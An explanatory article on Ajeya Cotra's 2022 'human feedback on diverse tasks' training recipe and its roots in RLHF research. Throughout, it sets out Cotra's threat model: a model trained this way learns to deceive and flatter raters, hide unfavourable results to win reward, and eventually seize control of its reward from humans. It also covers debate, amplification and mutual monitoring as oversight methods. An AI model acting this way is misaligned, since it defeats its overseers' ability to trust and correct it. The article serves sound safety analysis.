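# Human feedback on diverse tasks: the training recipe that 2022 forecasts assumed for transformative AI

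## What was "human feedback on diverse tasks", and why was it written down?

Human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT) is a method for training a very capable AI model. Ajeya Cotra named and defined it in *Without specific countermeasures*, a July 2022 essay for the blog Cold Takes. By her definition, a developer trains one powerful neural network to master many hard kinds of work at the same time, such as writing software, writing novels, playing games and forecasting. The developer uses reinforcement learning "on human feedback and other metrics of performance". In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training process adjusts it towards the kind of attempt that scored well. In HFDT, much of the score comes from people who judge what the model did.

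Despite the name, Cotra expected developers to mix human judgments with automatic signals, such as whether code compiled or how much computation the model used. She kept "human feedback" in the name to highlight the central role of human judgment in training. Her essay concentrates on the dangers of human feedback because researchers disagreed about whether it was dangerous. Many already agreed that fully automatic scoring was risky, she wrote, but were mostly optimistic about human feedback. She listed some approaches that fall outside the recipe: chaining together many small specialised models, using only automatic rewards, or programming the system by hand. The exclusion of automatic-only rewards matters for any later test of the forecast, because a developer who drops human judgment altogether is no longer following the recipe.

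Cotra offered HFDT as a route to "transformative AI", a term already in use at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaking foundation where she worked. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Holden Karnofsky, 2016) defined it roughly as AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2019) says most readers took the term to mean something much smaller, partly because people were already talking about a "fourth industrial revolution". Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show the scale he meant. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution is far larger than the change around the Black Death or the two world wars.

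Cotra's wording follows Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), which describes AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". That phrase specifies how large the effect must be, but not which abilities the AI needs. Cotra narrowed it by saying the change would come through an explosion in scientific and technological research, which she thought could plausibly happen within 15 to 30 years. She has continued to mean a change of that size. In October 2025 she told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) had become a watered-down term, and that she saw a pretty good chance that the world in 2050 would be as different from today's as today's is from the hunter-gatherer era.

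In her 2022 essay, Cotra called HFDT the "most straightforward vision" for transformative AI that she could imagine working with very little new technique, but she wrote that the story she told about it was "not my mainline picture". In her mainline picture, progress is slower, different models specialise in different work, and developers train large models continuously over many years, so the leading systems learn mostly from being used. Still, she did not think the simple story far-fetched. She put the chance of transformative AI within ten years at more than 5%, and thought that the sooner it came, the more likely it was to come in roughly this way.

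### The training vocabulary, on one small task

A developer might want a model that can repair faulty programs, such as a script that adds up a list of invoices but leaves out the last one. A programmer could try to write rules for finding such faults. Karnofsky illustrates that older approach with the chess program Deep Blue, whose programmers coded in that a captured queen was worth nine points. Machine learning instead trains a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers ("weights") that turn an input into an output. The weights start out more or less random, so the output is useless at first. The training process measures how well the model did on an example, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have done better, and nudges the weight in that direction. Repeating this procedure, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times produces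 skills that nobody programmed.

Developers apply it in stages, and the meaning of "did well" changes from one stage to the next. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in very large amounts of data. Much of that data is computer code, so the model learns what usually follows the first half of a script. This teaches it a good deal about programs but gives it no particular inclination to repair them. If shown the invoice script, it may simply continue it without fixing the fault, since people also write faulty scripts.

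In imitation training, the model learns to do what a recorded person did in the same situation. Cotra suggested that the recordings might be screen captures and logged keystrokes from employees' laptops. After training on enough recordings, a model given the script opens the file, runs it, compares the total with the invoices and looks at the loop, because the people in the recordings did so.

Reinforcement learning then lets the model work by itself. One complete attempt at the repair, from the first sight of the script to the last scored action, is an episode. Each episode consists of timesteps, and a timestep is one observation and one action: an error message appears on the screen, the model presses a key. At some timesteps, perhaps only the last, a reward arrives, which is simply a number. Training pushes the model to maximise the discounted sum of the rewards still to come before the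 episode ends:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ

Here r₁ is the next reward, rₙ is the last one in the episode, and γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes a hundred steps after r₁ counts for about 0.37. The sum includes nothing after the last timestep, so if the repaired script fails a month later, the model's total stays the same unless the trainers go back and lower the recorded reward.

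A rater (Cotra writes "human evaluator") can set the reward by reading the repaired script and scoring it for correctness, clarity and an honest account of what changed. Because people read slowly, developers usually collect raters' comparisons between pairs of attempts and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which attempt people would prefer. Training with this kind of feedback is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Alternatively, the trainers can run the repaired script on invoices whose total they already know and give a reward if the answer is right. This is called an outcome reward because it depends on the result rather than on anyone's opinion of the work.

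Cotra's software example combines human judgment with automatic measures. The model she imagines earns reward based on how efficiently its code runs, whether a compiler or human reviewer finds bugs, and how raters judge its style. She compares this to an employee whose standing depends on the opinion of a boss who relies heavily on sales figures.

The mixture matters because the two signals can conflict. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reported on fixes that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults with automatic tests. The projects' maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. METR was studying a benchmark, not a training run, but a trainer who rewarded only passing tests would have given those fixes full reward.

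### Magma, Alex and the three assumptions

Cotra wrote the recipe down so that she could ask whether a company using a specific training process to build stronger and stronger models would keep control of them. In her experience, conversations about AI takeover tended to drift towards whether people would heed warning signs, or whether anyone would build such dangerous systems at all. She assumed answers to those questions so that she could focus on the training itself.

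She described an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a single model, Alex, to do scientific research without supervision in fields from chip design and biotechnology to machine learning itself. Alex works at an ordinary computer, as a remote employee would, taking in images of the screen and producing keystrokes. Magma keeps Alex on its own servers during a "lab" phase. It then connects a huge number of copies, perhaps millions, to the outside world and continues training them on the results of their research.

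Karnofsky had tried something similar a year before. He imagined an AI playing a game in which the goal was to cause scientific progress, with a panel of human judges rating how fast the progress was going, but he called the idea wildly impractical. He thought developers would more likely train different AIs for different research roles, with some judging the others' work. Cotra's version keeps the human judges but has them score a great many separate tasks, which they could more plausibly do. She acknowledged that using one model for everything was a simplification, as were the assumptions that Magma trains Alex from scratch in one giant run, that a clean line separates the lab from deployment, and that AI has not yet changed the world much when Alex arrives. She considered the story very unlikely to come true in exactly this form, but did not think a more realistic version would change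 its main conclusions.

She argued that a model able to do research would also understand how its trainers score it. Raters make predictable mistakes, so a fix that only looks correct, or an answer that flatters the rater, sometimes scores higher than honest work would. Training would therefore favour a model that does whatever scores well, including deceiving people when that raises its score. She called this "playing the training game". This would do only modest damage in the lab. But once copies of the model were doing research faster than people could follow, the way to get the highest reward would be to take control of the reward, and the people who give it would be an obstacle. She thought a model that had picked up other goals during training would have much the same reason to seize control.

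She judged a takeover more likely than not, provided that three things hold:

- Racing forward: companies try hard to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat humanity.
- HFDT scales far: the same recipe, with larger models and harder tasks, eventually yields models that can advance frontier research on their own.
- Naive safety effort: companies work to make models behave well in everyday situations and take only the most obvious steps against a takeover.

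Cotra treated these three assumptions differently. She thought the second was plausible enough to examine, but said she would not defend it in the essay. She adopted the first and third as a starting point for discussion and "not because I believe they are true". She added that competition might lead to racing forward after all, and that the naive safety effort might then follow. She was not confident even in the conditional claim, and it gives no overall probability of takeover unless someone assigns probabilities to the assumptions.

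She also wrote the recipe down to persuade. Some machine-learning researchers had told her that they thought a scenario like this was much more likely than she did, but that the danger from power-seeking models was much smaller. A recipe they already believed in gave both sides a shared starting point for the argument. She also thought ordinary safety work would fix the failures that customers notice, such as prejudiced speech or a deleted codebase, so a company could deploy a model like Alex in good conscience without ever having considered a takeover.

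### What had to be true for the recipe to work

Cotra did not defend "HFDT scales far", so whether the recipe could produce transformative AI depends on conditions she mostly took for granted. She conceded in a footnote that it might fail, for example because the necessary model was too expensive or nobody could produce tasks that were hard and varied enough. Besides a large enough model, the recipe needs training that meets three requirements.

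The raters must distinguish sound work from poor work often enough that the reward tracks real skill, even as the work approaches the frontier of a science. This is in some tension with the rest of her argument, which depends on raters being regularly fooled. The two can both hold if raters are right often enough to teach the skill and wrong often enough to also teach deception, but meeting both conditions is harder than meeting either one alone.

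The tasks had to be varied because practice at fixing invoice scripts might make a model better only at fixing invoice scripts. Cotra needed the skills to carry over to problems that no trainer had set, and she relied on the breadth of the training tasks, on top of broad pretraining, to achieve this.

The episodes must be long enough for research, which takes far longer than the minutes needed for the invoice repair. In the *Appendices* that Cold Takes published with the essay, Cotra describes a single episode that begins with an odd phenomenon, continues through hypotheses and experiments, and ends with a written paper. She thought such tasks could take many millions of timesteps.

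## How was the training supposed to work, step by step?

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra describes training an imaginary model, Alex, in four stages. Alex learns to predict, then to imitate people, then to earn reward on set tasks, and finally to earn reward from real work once the company Magma has deployed it. Alex remains one network throughout, but each stage changes its training material and the measure of success.

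A single job can illustrate all four stages. Suppose an agricultural research team has harvest yields from 400 field plots, half of them treated with a new fertiliser, and wants a program that calculates how much the fertiliser raised the yield. Where a storm destroyed the crop, the record-keeper typed a zero. A program that averages each group, zeros included, will run without an error message but give the wrong answer.

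### What the model sees, types and remembers

Magma wants Alex to do whatever a scientist can do from a desk, including searching the web, writing email, using design and mathematics software, joining calls with colleagues and training other machine-learning models. The screen images and keystrokes are a simplification, since Cotra expected a real system to have several channels in formats better suited to machines. At any timestep Alex can also do nothing, which is the right choice while a long calculation runs. In the harvest job, Alex would see the team's request, then the file opened as a table, then an editor in which its program appears letter by letter, and finally the program's output.

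Alex needs a memory, because a model that saw only the current screen would have lost the request by the time it opened the editor. In the appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra sketched one possible design, based on a recurrent neural network, which passes a set of internal numbers (its "hidden state") from each timestep to the next. She chose a recurrent design because it is easier to picture, but noted that transformers, which look back over a fixed stretch of recent input, were more common in leading language models in 2022. Both designs had trouble retaining information over the millions of timesteps that a research task might take.

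She therefore added a memory bank. At each timestep, Alex can store some of its internal numbers and request earlier ones that might be relevant, which become part of its input at the next timestep. The bank is empty at the start of every episode, so Alex begins each attempt with the skills in its trained weights but no memory of previous attempts. Alex can also use the computer as external memory by writing itself notes or setting calendar reminders. If a note saying that zeros mean lost crops led to a better harvest program, training would favour note-taking.

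Cotra thought this design was very unlikely to be right in its details. Magma might find a better architecture, or cut long episodes into shorter pieces, which she said might also lower the risk that the model comes to seek power. Her wider argument requires only a model that can process long sequences, remember useful information across many timesteps, and handle very varied inputs and actions.

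At every timestep in the sketch, Alex also predicts what it will see next and what the episode's final reward will be. Predicting the next observation teaches Alex how a computer responds to its actions. Predicting the reward helps it link an early decision, such as whether to look through the yield column, to a score that arrives much later.

### Prediction, then imitation

The prediction stage uses many different datasets, including text and video, and it needs no raters because the data already contain what comes next. For the harvest job, the relevant material would be the many existing analysis scripts, statistics tutorials and forum threads, some written by people who found that their software had stored missing values as zeros. The training process gives the model the first part of such a thread and scores how well it predicts the rest.

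Cotra expected this stage to produce general understanding as well as a store of facts. A model can predict one narrow type of text by memorising it, and can predict many types passably from crude statistics. She argued that a network has to learn deeper regularities about how physical things behave and how people think to predict many types very accurately. She expected Alex to develop this understanding further than the language models of 2022 because it would be larger and would train on harder and more varied data.

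For the imitation stage, Magma records an employee who opens the harvest file, scrolls down, sorts the yield column, notices a run of zeros and types a line of code that leaves them out. The training process compares Alex's action with the employee's at each point and does not score the finished program. If the employee overlooked the zeros, Alex would be trained to overlook them too.

In Cotra's scenario, imitation only has to get Alex to do roughly the sorts of things a person does at a computer, whereas an untrained network would press keys at random. The next stage depends on that start because reward can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows sometimes, and random typing would almost never produce a working program. Cotra said explicitly that Magma would not stop at imitation, because the company wants a model that reaches difficult goals in ways people would not have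 thought of.

### Reinforcement learning and the quantity it maximises

In the third stage, Alex works on its own in episodes that vary in length, as chess games do. The reward may come from a person, a game engine or another model. Magma's engineers arrange the tasks into a curriculum that draws on different skills and fields of knowledge, to prepare Alex for the unfamiliar problems of ordinary research. Cotra expected the curriculum to include tasks designed to encourage long-range planning and unusual solutions.

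Textbooks call the discounted sum that this training maximises the return. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, gives a short rule that links the return at one timestep to the return at the next:

Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁

Here Gₜ is the return from timestep t to the end of the episode, rₜ is the reward that follows the action taken at t, and γ is the discount factor. Gₜ is the sum of rₜ and the discounted return from the next timestep onward.

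The discount factor, γ, sets how far into the future rewards still count in the model's training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls an agent short-sighted when γ is close to zero. *Reinforcement Learning* also interprets γ as assuming a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends at the next step. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which gives a rough idea of how many steps ahead still count for much. That total is 10 when γ is 0.9, the case worked through in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), and 10,000 when γ is 0.9999.

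Suppose the harvest job takes 4,000 timesteps and brings three rewards. Alex receives 0.2 when the program first runs without an error, 3,000 steps after the start. It receives 0.3 when the program finds the right answer in a practice file, 500 steps later, and 0.5 from raters at the final step. With γ at 0.9999, the return at the first timestep is about 0.69. With γ at 0.999, it is about 0.03 for the same work and scores. The raters' approval would then add almost nothing to the return for the early decision to inspect the data.

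Cotra gives no value for the discount factor γ and puts the word "discounted" in brackets. An episode that ends has a finite total reward even without discounting, so Magma could set γ to 1. If Magma did discount, it would need a γ extremely close to 1, because a research task can take millions of timesteps. With γ at 0.999999, a reward a million steps away keeps about 37% of its value. Magma could reduce this problem by giving rewards along the way, but someone would then have to decide which intermediate steps deserve them.

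### Who or what sets the reward

Cotra gave five examples of the tasks Alex might practise on. In most of them, people and automatic measures share the scoring.

| Task | What earns reward | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics puzzles, such as olympiad problems | A quick answer that is correct or close to it | People judge how close the answer is; the measure of speed may be time, computation, human help used or lines of proof |
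| Games such as chess, Go, StarCraft and poker | A high score, a good chance of winning, sensible play | The game and human experts; a win by cheating may earn much less than an honest loss |
| Writing software | Efficient code, few bugs, good style | Measurements of the running program, a compiler or interpreter, and human reviewers |
| Answering questions on many topics | Answers that seem true and helpful; false, overconfident or unhelpful ones lose reward | Human evaluators |
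| Advice on business decisions and new products | Promising ideas that turn out well in practice; illegal or immoral plans may lose reward | Human evaluators, together with the results when people act on the advice |

The games row is the clearest case of an automatic reward in a recipe named after human feedback. Evaluators may choose to use the game's score as the reward, but they can overrule it if they find that Alex cheated. Similarly, in Cotra's analogy, sales figures affect an employee's standing only as far as the manager trusts them. In her baseline, people choose the tasks and the reward signals so that Alex behaves in ways they find desirable when they inspect its actions and the results.

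A human rater can catch mistakes in the harvest program that an automatic check would miss. The check might run the program on an invented file in which the effect of the fertiliser is already known. If that file contains no destroyed plots, a careless program passes. A rater who opens the real data can ask what the program did with the zeros from destroyed plots and whether the report states how uncertain the estimate is. A rater in a hurry may ask neither question, so the whole recipe depends on the quality of the raters.

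In her essay, Cotra expected human feedback to be especially important but said little about why. She had given a reason in October 2021 in *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, a call for research proposals, where she warned against training powerful models on a simple number such as quarterly profit. A capable model might find that the easiest way to raise the number was to steal, manipulate the people who keep the accounts, or win over regulators so that it could sell shoddy products. People who evaluate the model's actions directly can penalize obvious theft and reward the model for explaining why a proposal is good.

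That is a better reason to want human judgment than to predict that companies will rely on it. Cotra recognised that some actions are too complicated for raters to follow, and that a rater who penalises everything unfamiliar produces a less valuable model, which might lose out to one trained on profit. The forecast that human judgment would stay central therefore depends on companies deciding that it is worth having a less valuable model, or on raters getting better at judging difficult work.

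### Correcting the training when something goes wrong

Raters also apply Magma's standards of conduct, rewarding Alex for being honest and helpful and penalising it for deceit or harm, while researchers watch for failures. Suppose the researchers find that Alex leaves unfavourable plots out of an analysis when the request hints that the sponsor hopes for a large effect. In the workflow Cotra describes, they would write many training episodes with similar temptations, or tell raters to penalise such omissions more heavily. After further training, they would test Alex on new temptations and keep checking whether the behaviour came back.

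Someone may notice that a reward was wrong some time after Alex has received it. Cotra explained how Magma would handle this in replies to readers of *Without specific countermeasures* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many AI safety researchers write. The trainers would go back to the record, change the reward and run the update again with the new value.

In the harvest case, the raters award 0.5 for a clear and plausible report. Two weeks later, an agronomist on the team discovers that the program counted the destroyed plots as real harvests, and the trainers change the 0.5 to −0.5. With γ at 0.9999, the return drops from about 0.69 to about 0.02 at the first timestep and from 0.5 to −0.5 at the final one. The correction lowers the return at every timestep, so it also counts against the early decision to skip inspecting the data.

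Peter McCluskey, a reader, objected that training on near-term results is easier and faster, so a company in a race would probably produce a model with little interest in the distant future. Cotra replied that editing rewards was "actually pretty default". Magma could assign its best-guess reward immediately, so training never had to wait, and revise it as information came in. An episode might last only an hour, but its reward could reflect events long afterwards. She thought companies would want this because it makes a model better at long-range planning.

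The formula's sum still stops at the end of the episode, but this practice lets the rewards inside it depend on what happens later. Cotra thought this would push Alex to care about its recorded score after all revisions, and that Alex could learn to accept a low score today for a better one next month. She also used this to explain why punishing bad behaviour after the fact might fail, since Alex could learn to avoid only what people are likely to discover.

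Carl Shulman, who had introduced Cotra to many of the essay's arguments, argued that if trainers can change an old score at any time, even a model trained only on short tasks has a reason to care who will control the records later. Some researchers had hoped that such a model would have no reason to plot about the distant future. Another reader doubted that changing scores would have this effect on a model that had come to value something other than reward, such as not hurting people. Cotra answered that the repeated updates would favour models that care either about the final score or about something that a high score helps them achieve. Neither side had an experiment to settle the question, because the models of 2022 lacked the understanding of their own training that the argument requires.

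### Training on real work

After Magma connects copies of Alex to the internet, it may also let some of them spend money or operate machinery remotely. The copies can specialise, partly by learning a field from a few examples during an episode and partly through further training. In Cotra's account, deployment changes where the training tasks come from.

Alex still receives human and automatic scores, but training now also uses results from the outside world. Cotra suggested the computing efficiency of the chips that Alex designs, the performance of new models it trains, whether experiments support its hypotheses, and how much money it makes for Magma in a day. Such results are harder to fake than a persuasive report, but they come late and have many causes. Sales of a new chip, for example, depend on the competition as well as the chip's design.

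For the harvest program, the team no longer has a practice file with a known answer, because the work is meant to find out something nobody knows. Raters can still read the code and the report on the day Alex delivers them, but the more informative score comes a season later, when other farms have used the fertiliser and weighed their crops. Magma can give a provisional reward at once and revise it after the harvest, as it would revise a mistaken score in the lab, though a bad summer might still make a sound analysis look wrong.

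Cotra expected people to lose track of the details as research sped up. A copy of Alex could write hundreds of lines of code or read thousands of pages within minutes, and other copies would build on its results. Raters could not judge many of the decisions in isolation. One of her examples was how many widgets a particular factory in Tulsa should make this quarter. Raters would instead judge by broad outcomes, such as whether profits were rising and whether people seemed better off. People would still give the reward, but they would base it far less on examining the work itself.

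### Where the baseline ends

Cotra called the simplest version of this process "baseline" HFDT, which uses only techniques that developers had already applied to leading models by 2022. Alex differs from those models in the size and design of its network, the quality and quantity of its data, and the difficulty and variety of its tasks. She thought a team with a suitable untrained network, enough computing power and a very large budget for human labour could potentially start such a project right away.

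She placed two groups of methods outside the baseline because nobody had yet used them successfully to train a leading model. One group gives feedback on what happens inside the network. In baseline training, a rater of the harvest program sees Alex's actions and their results, such as the code, the report and perhaps a recording of the session. Researchers who could read the network's internal numbers might find that it represented the zeros as lost crops while Alex had reported them as harvests, and they could penalise that mismatch. A cruder method would penalise some feature of the processing, such as how long the model thinks, on the theory that lying takes longer than telling the truth.

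The other group of methods strengthens the judge. In amplification, a person evaluates a hard piece of work with the help of AI systems that answer smaller questions about it. In debate, models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. Both try to break a claim that is too hard for the judge into parts that anyone can check. The harvest program suits this approach fairly well, because a person can check whether plot 212 shows a yield of zero, whether the storm report lists that plot, and whether the program leaves it out. The appendices on Cold Takes express doubt that people can do the same with a question such as whether an action is honest and harmless. The only systematic study of debate that Cotra knew of, which used human debaters, concluded that the dishonest side often had a winning strategy. Even a method that worked might need more computation or data than the baseline,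 which would tempt companies to cut corners.

The baseline and "advanced" versions of these techniques differ in degree. Cotra expected even baseline training to include elementary forms of amplification, and WebGPT, a model that searches the web to answer questions, already gave people a simple way to consult an AI. The baseline also includes requiring Alex to justify its actions to a rater. She reserved "advanced" for versions that reliably let human supervision keep pace with the model, so that it cannot find ways to deceive its supervisors during training. She knew of no strong evidence that anyone could build such a version.

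The appendices also list measures that go beyond taking good behaviour at face value. Magma could train raters to recognise manipulation and tell them to reward honest procedure over good results. It could also have different models monitor one another after deployment and reward some of them for exposing a takeover plan. Several of these measures would keep the broad training process, with the same stages and mixture of rewards, so a developer could go beyond the baseline and still be using human feedback on diverse tasks.

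## Which existing techniques was it built from, and how far had each got by mid-2022?

Cotra named four techniques that developers had already used to train leading models: predicting the next word or image, imitating people, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and reinforcement learning from automatic rewards. The developers published most of their methods and results, which support her claim that the recipe needed nothing fundamentally new, at least in its algorithms. However, the tasks in the published runs were far shorter and easier than Alex's, and in one of her examples reinforcement learning contributed less than her list implies.

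### Prediction, imitation and automatic scores

Prediction was the most mature of the four by mid-2022. Cotra cited GPT-3 and PaLM, language models from OpenAI and Google, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, but even much smaller models needed a lot of text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues pretrained models of 1.3 to 13 billion weights on 200 to 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and Wikipedia.

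Pretraining taught a model to read and write, but not to do a particular job. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues connected GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. The pretrained model could understand a page and compose an answer, but it could not operate the browser because it had not been trained on the command format. They therefore recorded people answering about 6,000 questions in the same browser, at around 15 minutes per question, and trained the model to imitate their commands.

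Cotra's example of imitation before reinforcement learning was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft. She thought its skill was narrow. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, a program for the game Dota, had played far more games than any person, so they had arguably memorised large numbers of move sequences. She thought language models reacted more sensibly to unfamiliar requests, and her recipe begins with the same broad prediction training as theirs.

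In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine video games by imitating expert play and learning from people's choices between pairs of recorded attempts, without using the game's score as a reward. The agents beat those trained only by imitation in seven of the games and outperformed humans in two. OpenAI later used the same combination of demonstrations and human judgments to train its language models.

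Reinforcement learning from automatic rewards is older than RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari game scores as a comparison for the main experiment in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. An agent saw the last four frames of a game, chose a move, and received a reward when the score changed. They limited each reward to between −1 and 1, set the discount factor γ at 0.99 and trained for 50 million timesteps, which took about a day. Such rewards take almost no computation, but in the racing game Enduro the agent rarely earned any because random moves seldom took its car past another, so it had trouble learning.

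Developers of language models had no measure as reliable as a game score. Researchers often judged summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched raters' preferences about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate people, and about 50% of the time, the same as chance, on summaries from a model trained with RLHF. When they selected summaries for high ROUGE scores, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than when they used a reward model trained on human choices.

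### How a model learns from people's comparisons

With a reward model, people don't have to score every attempt. Christiano and colleagues noted that their kind of agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and that paying someone to watch all of it would cost too much. Using a reward model, they needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

Language model developers applied the method in three steps. In one of the posts that Stiennon and colleagues used for summarising, a young man asks for tips because he is cycling to the beach the next day for his first date.

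The developer first collects comparisons. A pretrained model that has learned to imitate human summaries writes several summaries of the post. A rater reads the post and picks the better of two summaries. One might mention only a date at the beach, while the other adds that it is the poster's first ever and that he is nervous. Raters compare summaries rather than score them because people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, as Christiano and colleagues found.

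The developer then fits the reward model. This is usually a copy of the imitation-trained model, altered so that it outputs a single number instead of text. Training adjusts its weights, written θ, to minimise this loss:

loss(θ) = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

Here x is the post, y⁺ is the summary the rater chose, y⁻ is the one the rater rejected, and r is the reward model's score. E is the average over the comparisons. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two summaries' scores into a probability that a rater would choose the first.

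If the reward model gives the chosen summary 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73% that the rater would prefer the chosen summary. The loss is then about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be about 27% and the loss about 1.31, so training would push the scores towards the rater's order. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, and works like the Elo ratings of chess players. Only differences between scores matter, so Stiennon and colleagues could set the average score of the human-written summaries at 0.

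In the last step, the developer uses the reward model to train the summariser, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes a summary, receives a score, and adjusts its weights to make summaries with high scores more likely. OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for this. The full reward includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x))

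Here π(y | x) is the probability the policy in training gives to summary y, π₀(y | x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, a standard measure of drift. In the summary experiments, the reward model gave one score at the end and γ was 1, so the discounted sum from the earlier sections reduces to R.

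Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05. At that value, a summary that has become 1,000 times more likely than it was under the starting model loses about 0.35 from its score. If it scored 1.5, it keeps about 1.15, which is still higher than a summary that scored 1.0 and whose probability has not changed. If it has become a million times more likely, it loses about 0.69 and ends up lower, at about 0.81.

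The penalty matters because the reward model learned only from the kinds of summary that raters saw, so its scores become unreliable on very different text. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties. Raters liked the summaries better at first, but with more optimisation the summaries got worse while the predicted scores stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices. The final reward models also favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger of the two models scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while a separate group of raters preferred it 76.4% of the time.

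Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes helps keep the reward model useful. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, some of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score. They returned the ball in the same pattern indefinitely.

### Robots, video games and summaries

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks, such as moving a one-legged robot to the right, and on seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the agents. Each agent began by acting at random, and the experiments involved no language or pretraining. Contractors with short instructions watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the clip in which "better things happen". Each choice took three to five seconds, so an experiment needed only 30 minutes to five hours of human time.

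On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match agents that learned from the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The agents learned substantially in most games but failed to clear the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, training on human judgments produced a better driver than training on the game's score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car. Each task had only one run with human raters, and one of the researchers supplied the judgments for two of the robot tasks.

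Christiano and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function, using 900 human comparisons in less than an hour. They estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in rater time at the US minimum wage. Human judgment was affordable for a game, but work that takes hours to judge would need a far larger budget.

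OpenAI researchers then applied the method to language. In an early attempt at summarising, the raters liked text that the researchers thought poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their raters closely and checking their agreement throughout. The raters came from a freelancing site and two labelling companies and worked for thousands of hours. They made 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, each summary at most 48 tokens long.

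Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-weight model trained with RLHF to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage, but after adjustment for length, raters still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-weight RLHF model about 65% of the time. Some of the skill carried over to news articles, which the models summarised well without any training on news.

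The experiment did not show that training on judgments works better than training on demonstrations for the same human effort, because Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. They argued that judgments were more likely to scale to tasks that people find hard or slow to demonstrate, and Cotra's recipe eventually reaches such tasks. Their reward model, loss and drift penalty became the template for WebGPT and for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model.

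### Web research, instructions and conversation

WebGPT, built by Nakano and colleagues, came closest to the way Cotra's Alex works at a computer. It could take up to 100 actions, which included searching, following links, scrolling, looking for a phrase on a page and quoting passages, and it then wrote an answer from its quotations. At each step, its only memory of earlier steps was a written summary of its situation, a much simpler arrangement than the memory bank Cotra sketched.

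The researchers hired 56 contractors, most with at least an undergraduate degree, for the demonstrations and comparisons. The contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers at roughly ten minutes each, or around 3,600 hours in total. Judging the answers was much easier because the contractors only had to check whether the quoted sources or common knowledge supported each claim, not research the questions themselves.

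Nakano and colleagues used the reward model for reinforcement learning, as in the summary work. They also tried having the imitation-trained model write up to 64 answers to each question and keeping the one with the highest score. Raters preferred the model trained with reinforcement learning to the one trained only by imitation 58% of the time, and they preferred the best of 64 answers to that same baseline 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little.

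The best version of WebGPT used no reinforcement learning. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The researchers suggested that extra attempts at each question gave the model more chances to find good pages, and that reinforcement learning more easily exploited flaws in the reward model. Cotra listed web-based question answering as a use of RLHF. That is true of some versions of WebGPT, but the published results are stronger evidence for using human judgment than for using reinforcement learning.

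Training was difficult even with short browsing episodes. The final answer affected the score slightly more than the browsing did but took far fewer steps, so the researchers followed each browsing episode with 15 practice episodes in which the model wrote new answers from the same quotations. This made training about twice as efficient. A research project has many more steps between the first decision and the result, and no obvious final step to practise separately.

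*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a much wider range of requests. About 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, wrote sample answers for imitation training, which used about 13,000 prompts. To train the reward model, they also ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts. They ranked four to nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs of answers to train on. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels because the reward model scored the answers.

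Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. About 46% asked the model to generate text, such as a short story about a bear at the beach. Another 12% asked open questions, 11% asked for ideas, and the rest included chat, rewriting, summarising and classification. Over 96% were in English. The tasks varied, but nearly all of them produced text that a person could read in a few minutes. Each episode was one prompt and one reply.

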